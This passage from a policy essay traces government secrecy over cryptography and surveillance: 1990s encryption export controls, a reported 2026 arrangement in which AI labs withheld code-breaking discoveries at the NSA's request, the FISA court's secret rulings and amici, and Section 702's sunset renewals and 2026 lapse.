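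An earlier group of cleared reviewers had been less useful. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept a copy of each key. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher and classified it. Five outside experts read the cipher and reported in July 1993 that they saw no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way for users to defeat the feature that gave the government its copy of the key. The five were right about the cipher, but it was only one part of the system. The National Research Council's committee could examine the whole policy, including whether it made sense.

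### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

President Clinton did not immediately take the committee's advice. In November 1996 he moved most encryption products from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys.

Exporters wanted to argue that controls were pointless because foreigners could buy equally strong products elsewhere. Clinton's order blocked this argument by declaring that questions about foreign availability could not be put to the public or a judge without exposing classified information. Six months earlier, the cleared committee had found that the policy could be debated without classified information. Commerce's authority was also odd, since the export statute behind it had lapsed in 1994 and presidents were relying on emergency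 powers.

In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. A year later it announced it would give up most of the remaining limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could now sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review by the government. Programmers could post source code online if they emailed officials the address. Some controls remained, including limits on sales to foreign governments and a ban on exports to a few hostile countries. The NSA could also still review products before they went abroad.

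### What forced the change?

The timing suggests that court rulings did not force the government to relax the controls. When the administration announced its retreat in September 1999, Bernstein had won on appeal, but trial judges had ruled for the government in the *Karn* and *Junger* cases. Two weeks later the government got its rehearing in Bernstein's case, so it might still have won. The courts probably did affect the terms, since the new rules were most lenient toward published source code, the subject of all three lawsuits.

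Cheap code breaking did more to discredit the official limits. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that also backed Bernstein's lawsuit, showed a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The group published the design in a book because printed code was exempt from the controls. Two months later the administration raised the limit on freely exportable encryption to 56 bits, the key length the machine had already broken.

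The machine's main effect was commercial. Customers who had read in the newspaper that someone could break 56-bit encryption in a weekend had a reason to buy something stronger, and foreign companies were selling it. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The machine's ability to break codes can't be the reason the ceiling disappeared altogether, since trying every 128-bit key would have taken it more than four billion trillion times as long as trying every 56-bit key.

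The administration had tried to close this gap through diplomacy. In December 1998 it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to restrict mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. But governments differed over how strictly to apply the agreement, and in 1999 Germany endorsed strong encryption for everyone.

American companies responded to the lost sales with political pressure. More than 250 members of the House, a clear majority, cosponsored a 1999 bill that would have ended most of the controls. If the administration had done nothing, Congress might have written the new rules itself and left out the technical review.

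Foreign competition and industry pressure were probably the main causes. Companies could hardly have won if only American products had offered strong encryption, and foreign products would have mattered less to Washington if no American company had been losing sales. The National Research Council's committee helped by taking away the government's argument that only insiders could judge the question. Without a profitable industry on the researchers' side, the controls might have lasted much longer, as those on patents and nuclear data have.

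### The withheld discoveries of December 2026

The NSA is again asking cryptographers to hold back. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between frontier AI companies and the government began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

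The NSA asked the three companies to pause their cryptography research. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had done so, Anthropic since October and Google since November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The *New York Times* reported that the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

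The government made no official public statement until December 2, when it released two. In one, the National Cyber Director's office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Neither statement identified the companies, the systems or how the systems were affected.

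The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. As Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, the agency listed older methods that operators should find and remove, including some that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. It did not say that anyone had broken them.

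People outside had to guess. Rumors spread that RSA had been broken or that banks had only days left, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was real. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms and told journalists that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

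On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries, which the *Financial Times* had reported two days earlier. In a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026), they said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

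The next day Reuters reported that the NSA had shown companies proposed rules that would go much further. They would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

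OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide such matters on encryption. Others doubt the plan could work. AI companies employ researchers from many countries, some of whom could lose access to their own results. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Wheatley adds that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the American ones.

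### How does this compare with 1981?

As far as outsiders know, the government has again asked researchers to cooperate instead of ordering them to. Otherwise the two arrangements have little in common.

| | Voluntary review of 1981 | Arrangement reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Published, with Davida's dissent | Unpublished, and known mainly from unnamed sources |
| When the NSA steps in | When an author has a manuscript ready | While research is under way |
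| Who settles disputes | A five-member committee, three of them from an outside academy's list | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
| If the researcher refuses | The author can publish | Unknown |

A professor in 1981 could also turn down an NSA request more easily than an AI company can now, because the professor needed much less from the government. The same NSA director decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, and in June the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict one company's models with a private letter. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's hidden scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime".

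The case for secrecy is stronger now than it was in 1981. The NSA then worried that publication would help foreigners protect their messages, which would make eavesdropping harder but many other people safer. Today, a published method for breaking codes in use could expose hospital records and bank transfers before anyone replaced the software. Despite the talk of a secret regime, VandeHei considers the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking".

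That argument is stronger for the method of attack than for other details. System owners who don't know which algorithms are affected can't tell what to replace first. Naming the algorithms might show a rival where to search, though the NSA's list of methods to remove already offers hints.

Pausing research needs a separate justification from restricting disclosure. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, welcomes care in disclosing dangerous results but opposes slowing their discovery, because adversaries would keep looking. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also points out that people trust ciphers because others have spent decades trying to break them. Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products, but the point is old in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cite it in their statement, although both had reportedly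 paused such work.

### Who can check the decision to withhold?

The people best placed to check it are also involved in it. The AI companies know the facts and could object, but they helped decide what to reveal. The British agency could confirm that the discovery was valid, but it received the details in confidence. Members of the congressional intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general can ask for the file, but nobody has to tell the public if they do.

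A judge is unlikely to review the matter soon. No company has publicly complained of an order, so there may be nothing to appeal. Someone could request the records under FOIA, but the government would probably claim they were classified, as it did with the AI review framework. Because the companies cooperate, the NSA does not face a lawsuit like Bernstein's.

In 2017 the White House published the rules for deciding whether to disclose security flaws that the government knows about. Officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of fixing a flaw against its value for spying, with the NSA acting as secretariat. The rules allow exceptions for information covered by agreements with private companies, and it is unclear whether officials used this process here. This matters more because the NSA both attacks and defends computers, so a weakness in a widely used cipher helps it spy but endangers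 the computers it is supposed to protect. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge.

Outside cryptographers could provide a better check. Before publishing separate research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, Anthropic showed it to the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group then publicly explained that the attack in the research would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI mention no such review of the withheld discoveries in their joint statement. The agencies could let a few members of the group read the discoveries and publish a short judgment on how serious they are and whether withholding them is justified. As the Clipper review showed, the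 reviewers would need to examine the whole decision as well as the mathematics.

Mathematicians can also prove that they have found something without revealing it. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true and gives away nothing else. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that some researchers now hide their results this way. For some kinds of attack, a lab might use such a proof to show that its discovery works. That would settle some of the rumors, but it would not show whether the government was right to keep the method secret.

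None of the public statements gives a date for releasing the details. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Replacing the cryptography in banks, satellites and medical devices takes years, so such a short deadline could do harm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, while Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Even after these moves, there may still be a case for secrecy, because the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. Officials will have a reason to keep the method secret as long as old messages matter to someone. With a fixed date for outside review, they would have to explain why that reason still applies.

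## How did the FISA court's secret rulings come to light?

Judges have played only a small part in the other secrecy regimes, but in 1978 Congress created a court to secretly approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is usually called the FISA court, after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. From 2006 it let the NSA collect records of nearly every phone call in the United States, and the public learned of this only in 2013, through a leak.

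### A court that hears one side

For decades, presidents had ordered wiretaps for national security without asking a judge. Senate investigators found in the mid-1970s that the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of telegrams. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that officials need a judge's approval to wiretap domestic groups for security reasons, but had not decided whether they need it to wiretap foreign agents.

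The chief justice chooses the FISA court's 11 judges from sitting federal trial judges, for terms of up to seven years, and nobody has to confirm the choices. The judges keep their ordinary jobs, in places as far apart as Oregon and Mississippi, and take turns handling applications. In mid-2013, Republican presidents had appointed 10 of the 11 to the federal bench, and critics objected that one person had picked them all for the FISA court. Three other judges hear appeals on a Court of Review.

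To wiretap someone in the United States, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone or account in question. An application goes through these steps:

1. An agency, usually the FBI, sets out the facts under oath, and the attorney general or a senior deputy approves the application.
2. Justice Department lawyers send the court a proposed version at least seven days before they want a decision.
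3. The court's staff lawyers question the government and write an analysis for the judge.
4. If the judge has doubts, the government can add facts, ask for less or drop the request.
5. The judge rules on the final version, sometimes after a hearing that only government lawyers attend.

Nobody represents the target when the FISA court considers a wiretap application, since a warning would defeat the wiretap. Judges also approve criminal wiretaps without hearing from the target, but the police normally have to tell the person afterwards, and a defendant can challenge the evidence at trial. Most targets of FISA surveillance never learn of it. When prosecutors have used the results, judges have almost always refused to show the defense the wiretap application.

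Prosecutors did not always give defendants the notice of FISA surveillance that the law required. In a Supreme Court case decided in early 2013, the government assured the justices that prosecutors told defendants when evidence came from such surveillance. According to Donohue's *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021), the *New York Times* then revealed that prosecutors had not been doing so. Officials changed the practice, but their definition of evidence "derived from" surveillance was still classified in 2021.

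From 1978 to 2001 the court issued more than 14,000 orders and one public opinion. In that opinion, from 1981, it ruled that it had no authority to approve physical searches. The Reagan administration had asked for that ruling because it wanted to carry out such searches on the president's own authority.

### Do the judges ever refuse?

Critics call the FISA court a rubber stamp. From 1979 through 2012, its judges turned down 11 of more than 33,900 applications. The Justice Department reported that it filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and that the court approved them all.

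Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, answered them in 2013, explaining that the staff send back weak proposals, so these rarely become final applications. Over three months that year, about 24 percent of the government's submissions changed substantially after the court asked questions or took action. He also pointed out that judges had refused only 5 of 13,593 ordinary criminal wiretap applications from 2008 through 2012.

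Since 2015, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has published its own count. It includes proposals that the government abandoned after learning that a judge would not grant them. The figures for wiretaps and physical searches look quite different from the Justice Department's:

| Proposed applications | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
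| Granted with modified orders | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied | 0 | 3 |

Judges changed or refused about a quarter of the proposals in 2024 and nearly two-fifths in 2025. Some of the changes were probably minor, since shortening an order or adding a reporting requirement counts as modifying it.

These numbers are good evidence that the judges and their staff read the applications, but they can't show whether the judges interpret the law correctly. A staff lawyer can spot weak evidence against a suspect, but will find it much harder to reject a new reading of a statute if the court hears only from people who want it adopted.

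### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect Americans' phone records without going to the FISA court, although Congress had made the 1978 Act the only lawful route. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2004, Justice Department lawyers looked for ways to fit parts of the program into the statute.

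For the phone records, they settled on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress had passed after the September 11 attacks. By 2006 it let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorized terrorism investigation. The lawyers argued that terrorists' calls were in the phone companies' files, but nobody knew where, and that analysts could trace a suspect's contacts only by searching a complete collection. They concluded that all the records were relevant, including those of millions of people whom nobody suspected.

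Judge Malcolm Howard accepted this in May 2006, in an order that did not explain why the statute allowed it. The court renewed the program about every 90 days. By the government's count, which Donohue quotes, 14 judges approved it 34 times. None of them wrote a full opinion on the question until Claire Eagan did in August 2013, more than seven years after the first order and almost three months after the program became public.

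The judges allowed analysts to search the records for a number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to particular terrorist groups. In 2012 analysts searched for fewer than 300 numbers. But each search could extend to the suspect's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If everyone had 75 contacts, a single search could return the records of more than 420,000 phones.

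### What the judges learned in 2009

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the suspicion rule since the program began. Every day, the agency's computers compared incoming records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the standard. The agency had repeatedly told the court that all the numbers on the list had met it.

Walton concluded that the rules protecting Americans' privacy had been broken so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The NSA said the violations happened because nobody at the agency had fully understood how the system worked technically. From March until September 2009, analysts generally needed the court's approval for each number they searched. That autumn, according to Donohue, Walton found that the agency had sent search results to an email list of 189 analysts,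 only 53 of whom had completed the required training.

Walton did not simply approve the NSA's requests, but he depended on the agency to report its own violations, and the agency had taken almost three years to report this one. The public also knew nothing about the dispute. Officials released the 2009 rulings in September 2013, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them.

### The leak and the appeals court

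On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a FISA court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over the records of all its customers' calls every day. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it. Donohue counts six FISA opinions that were public before the leak and nine more by the end of that year. By early 2021, 88 were public.

Some of the rulings came out because a judge insisted. In one case, the government identified a single opinion it had not already covered in another lawsuit and proposed to withhold all of it. The court refused, asked for better reasons, and eventually published much of the text.

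The leak also made it possible to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another FISA program because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't prove that anyone was monitoring them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could use the published order to show that the NSA was collecting its records. It sued within days.

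Meanwhile the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with five members, examined the program with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack.

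A majority of three also found the program unlawful. They accepted that officials had acted in good faith, but wrote that the program bore "almost no resemblance" to what Section 215 described, according to Techdirt (2014). The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the program was lawful and the majority's test of usefulness was too narrow. They argued that investigators also benefit from learning quickly that a foreign plot has no American contacts.

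On May 7, 2015, three judges of a federal appeals court in New York ruled unanimously for the ACLU, holding that Section 215 did not authorize the program. They reasoned that if a whole database was relevant because it might contain something useful, the government could also collect everyone's financial and medical records. They also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the government's reading of the law by renewing it, since the public and many legislators had not known about that reading.

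The ACLU's case doesn't quite prove that an opposing lawyer would have stopped the program in 2006, because the trial judge, William Pauley, heard both sides and upheld it. But the open case produced detailed opinions for and against the program within two years, whereas the FISA court had gone seven years without producing a full opinion.

Even then the FISA court did not change its position. Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015 but allowed 180 days to wind it down. Judge Michael Mosman approved collection for the interim and wrote that the New York judges, whose ruling did not bind him, had misread the law.

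### The repairs of 2015 and 2024

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 required the government to use a specific search term, such as a person or an account, when asking for records. The act also changed the court, partly along lines the oversight board had recommended.

The court had to name at least five people who could serve as amici, who are security-cleared outside lawyers, or sometimes technical experts, whom the court can appoint to argue before it. A judge who thinks an application raises a novel or significant question of law must appoint an amicus or explain in writing why that would not be appropriate.

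The Act also requires the director of national intelligence to review every significant opinion for release and publish as much of it as practicable. If the director withholds an opinion completely, the attorney general must publish a summary of its legal interpretation. The public should therefore learn of any new reading of the law, even if the facts of the case stay secret.

In 2024 Congress set a deadline of 180 days for this review. It also made appointing an amicus the normal practice in the yearly review of Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. Judges approve the rules for the whole program, not individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency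 Report* (2026). The collection also picks up Americans' messages with those foreigners, and agencies can search for those messages.

Publication has exposed abuses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Citing declassified documents, the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists improper searches for the messages of protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance* also reports an improper search for the messages of a sitting state judge.

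### What the amici changed

Judges appointed amici four times in 2015, according to emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018). In 2024 they made seven appointments, of five people. That is a small share of the cases, but most applications raise no new legal question. The five included David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, and Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo against the government in the same court.

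Amici sometimes win. In 2018 Judge James Boasberg agreed with three of them that the FBI's procedures broke the law because agents did not record which searches were for information about Americans. The Court of Review upheld his ruling in 2019, and the FBI had to change its procedures. In January 2025, in another case with an amicus, the court refused to let the government use a surveillance technique that did not meet the Act's requirements. ODNI (2025) announced the decision when it released the opinion that July.

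Amici can also have an effect when they lose. In 2015 amicus Amy Jeffress argued against letting the FBI search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan allowed the searches but ordered the FBI to report when they turned up Americans' messages.

The prospect of an amicus may discourage some requests. The courts' report for 2017 listed three proposals that the government dropped or rewrote after the court said it was considering appointing one. The journalist Marcy Wheeler, of emptywheel, thinks the government backed down to avoid the argument. Officials may instead have found a less contentious way to get what they needed, which would also be useful.

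The judge still decides whether a question is novel and whether an amicus is appropriate. In June 2015 Boasberg declined to appoint one in an emergency case on the new law, although the question was novel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [redacted], a U.S. Person*. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a law journal review of the first five years, found the record "mixed at best" and counted several significant cases in which nobody was appointed. Amici can't appeal on their own, and the judge has a say in which documents they see. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to strengthen their role, but the bill never became law.

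An amicus can test the government's legal argument much better than its factual claims. The judges who approved the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, did not notice the errors in them. An amicus who had read only the same papers might easily have missed those errors too.

### The ruling that stayed secret

The publication rule works only if officials obey it. In March 2025 the court approved Section 702 for another year, and officials published the opinion that September, just within the 180-day limit. The opinion revealed that the FBI had used a filtering tool to search for Americans' messages without counting the searches or recording the reasons for them.

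*Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io, 2026) summarizes reports by *WIRED* and the *New York Times* on the court's next yearly opinion, issued on March 17, 2026. The judge approved another year of surveillance, but found that analysts were using similar filters without the required approvals and records, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

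Congress received the classified opinion in April. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee then wrote to the administration that they expected it to be published within 15 days, in a letter reproduced by Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2026) in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Officials ignored the request. In July, Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the legal deadline.

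The deadline passed on September 13. In October Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff gave officials until November 6 to explain. On November 24 EPIC, a privacy nonprofit, sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. The statute behind Section 702 lapsed in June, but the court's approval allows collection to continue until March 2027, so the government is running the program under a ruling it won't publish.

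Outsiders have little hope of forcing the FISA court to release its secret opinions. After years of motions by the ACLU, both FISA courts said they lacked authority to decide whether the public has a constitutional right to see their opinions, according to Inside Privacy's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, objected that on the government's view no court could decide the question.

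The reforms of 2015 and 2024 have still made a difference. In 2006 almost nobody knew there was a ruling to ask about, whereas in 2026 senators, reporters and campaigners know the date of the opinion, its general subject and the law that officials are breaking. The public knows less about some other secrets. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a March speech in which Wyden told the Senate that another piece of secret law on Section 702 directly affects Americans' privacy, and that several administrations have refused to declassify it.

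### Would a special court suit AI?

A special court could let independent judges read the NSA's test results and decide whether a frontier AI model is dangerous enough to restrict, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Whether it would work would depend on how many cases it had, what law it applied and who explained the technology to the judges.

Specialized judges learn from seeing similar cases often, as the FISA court's staff do with hundreds of applications a year. A handful of companies build frontier models, and in June 2026 the government restricted two models with a single letter. At that rate, an AI court would hear only a few disputes a year, too few for its judges to learn from. It could even go unused. Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, one of the specialized courts Donohue lists, in 1996 to deport suspected terrorists on secret evidence, and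 it went at least 25 years without hearing a case. The argument for a special court would be stronger if Congress required approval for every release, because there might then be dozens of similar cases a year.

Judges also need a standard. For individual wiretaps, the FISA court applies probable cause, which other judges have interpreted for two centuries. Executive Order 14409 gives an AI court only a classified threshold that officials can change. A judge could check whether a model had crossed the threshold, but not whether the threshold was sensible. Congress would need to define publicly which abilities matter, how strong the evidence must be and whether officials must try something milder before a ban. A phrase such as "national security risk" would be easy to stretch, as the FISA court stretched "relevant" in 2006.

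The hardest problem might be technical. In 2009 the judges had to rely on an agency that did not understand its own database, and AI tests are easier to misread. A model's score on a hacking test can depend on which tools and how many attempts testers give it. A judge would need an expert who could rerun the tests and worked for neither the NSA nor the developer. Federal courts can already appoint such experts as special masters.

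The FISA court is unusual mainly because only the government appears before it, and there is little justification for doing the same in AI cases. A wiretap target must not know about the case, but an AI developer already knows its own model and will know if it can't sell it. So there is no need to exclude the developer's lawyers, although the government may want to withhold some evidence from them.

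Yahoo's experience shows what a company can expect in the existing court. In 2007 it refused to comply with warrantless surveillance orders. The court ruled against it, the government threatened fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008. Its lawyers had not been allowed to see some of the government's evidence. The Court of Review published a redacted opinion that left out Yahoo's name, so other companies and Yahoo's users could not tell who had fought the orders.

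Ordinary federal courts can also handle secrets. Since the 2000s, judges in Washington have heard challenges by Guantanamo Bay prisoners in which security-cleared defense lawyers read classified evidence. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site, was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. Ordinary courts can also rule quickly. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 17 days after the first newspaper article.

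Cleared advocates also have limits. A lawyer who has read classified evidence can't discuss it with the client, and an AI case may depend on a detail that only the client's engineers would recognize as wrong. The government can delay a clearance or invoke the state secrets privilege. Small developers may not be able to afford a specialist lawyer, and a developer's lawyer won't necessarily argue for its customers or for researchers who rely on the model. A judge could appoint an amicus for those customers and researchers, and clear one or two of the developer's engineers along with its lawyers.

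On balance, ordinary courts with cleared advocates look like the better choice while cases are few. The judges would hear both sides, their rulings would be public except for any parts there was reason to seal, and the developer could appeal. Congress could send all the cases to one court in Washington so that a few judges and experts build up experience. Congress would have to give that court clear authority to review the restrictions, since officials might otherwise argue that courts can't review them.

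Either kind of court would need a better publication rule than the FISA court has. The 2024 deadline failed because the officials who missed it also controlled the text. Congress could have the judge write a public version alongside the classified one, keeping all the legal reasoning and leaving out the test details. The government would then have a few weeks to ask a higher court to block specific passages. If it didn't ask, the judge would publish.

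## Do expiry dates restrain secret powers?

A publication deadline limits how long something stays secret. Congress can also limit how long the power itself lasts by adding a sunset clause, which makes the law lapse on a set day unless legislators renew it. Critics can then end the power by blocking renewal in one chamber, whereas repealing a permanent power takes both chambers and usually the president's signature.

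### Three different dates

A single order made under a power can also expire, and so can the secrecy around it. Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications from American companies, had an expiry date for each in 2026, months apart.

| | The power | A single order | The secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 surveillance | Lapsed June 12, 2026 | A court approval lasts a year, currently to March 17, 2027 | Officials had 180 days to publish the 2026 ruling, and missed the deadline |
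| Patent secrecy orders | No date | One year, renewable without limit | Ends with the order |
| Restricted Data | No date | No individual orders | No date |
| Review of frontier AI models | No date | No date | Usually ten years for classified documents |

An expiry date on an individual order does little by itself, since agencies renew more than 99 percent of patent secrecy orders each year. Legislators control the expiry date on the power itself, and Section 702 has the longest record of such dates.

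### Three renewals of Section 702

Congress passed Section 702 in July 2008 and set it to lapse at the end of 2012.

| Deadline | Senate vote | Renewed for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 73 to 23 | Five years |
| January 2018 | 65 to 34 | Nearly six years |
| April 2024 | 60 to 34 | Two years |

In 2012 the deadline helped the program's supporters. The Senate took up the bill in the last days of December, and supporters argued that any amendment would send it back to the House and risk a lapse. Senators rejected every amendment, including one to publish the FISA court's main rulings and one asking for an estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies had collected. Critics did get one disclosure that July, when intelligence officials, at Senator Ron Wyden's request, declassified a sentence saying that the court had at least once found some of the collection unreasonable under the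 Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The ruling itself came out only in August 2013, after the Snowden leak.

Legislators won more concessions in 2018. They required agencies to record every search for an American's messages, and Judge Boasberg relied on that rule later that year when he found the FBI's procedures unlawful. Congress also told the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. The FBI had obtained none of these orders by the end of 2022, according to the government's yearly counts, although this requirement had looked like the bigger concession.

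Before the 2024 vote, officials published a ruling that described improper searches for the messages of protesters and political donors. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans then failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two to win over Republican holdouts. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), the final law made 56 changes, including the 180-day publication rule and a ban on most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

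The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law's 2024 expiry date may not explain the drop, because the FBI had already begun to tighten its own rules, and the court has since found that agents used a filtering tool to make searches they did not count. CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics of the law disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

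### The lapse of 2026

The two-year term ran out on April 20, 2026. House leaders first proposed a five-year renewal with revisions, then an 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. About 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block it, and the House passed a ten-day extension instead (PBS 2026). On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher criminal penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI explain its searches about Americans in writing (ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026)). The Senate majority leader would not support the bill because it also contained an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency.

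The next day Congress passed a stopgap extending the law for another six weeks. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that Wyden agreed to support it in return for a letter from the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders about the court's secret March ruling. The ruling was still secret on June 3, when Wyden (2026) told every senator that a classified summary was available in the Senate's secure reading room.

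In early June, a compromise to renew Section 702 for three years without a warrant rule still looked possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally support the program refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Several last attempts failed, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12 for the first time.

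The deadline gave legislators leverage over an appointment unrelated to the text of the law. Trump named a permanent nominee the day before the lapse, though Pulte still served briefly.

Both sides are now arguing about whether this Congress or the next should vote on renewal. The Democrats won the House and Senate in November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new members arrive. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that next year would bring "a very different 702". Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that real reform had never felt so close. More than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal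 out of the defense bill, and negotiators had not settled the question by November 18.

### Could collection continue?

Surveillance could continue after the law expired, and it has. Congress provided that any order in force on the end date would run until its own expiry. The FISA court approved a year of surveillance in March, five weeks before the original deadline, so the agencies may keep collecting until March 17, 2027.

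Companies must also keep complying after the law lapses. Yahoo challenged an order issued under a temporary forerunner of Section 702, and in 2008 the FISA court made it comply even though that law had lapsed. Congress later strengthened the clause that keeps such orders in force, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). A company that refuses risks daily fines, as Yahoo did, while one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant rule, accuses the program's supporters of frightening legislators with a false claim that surveillance would "go dark" in June. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, agreed that the lapse was no "horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that a short extension could have removed.

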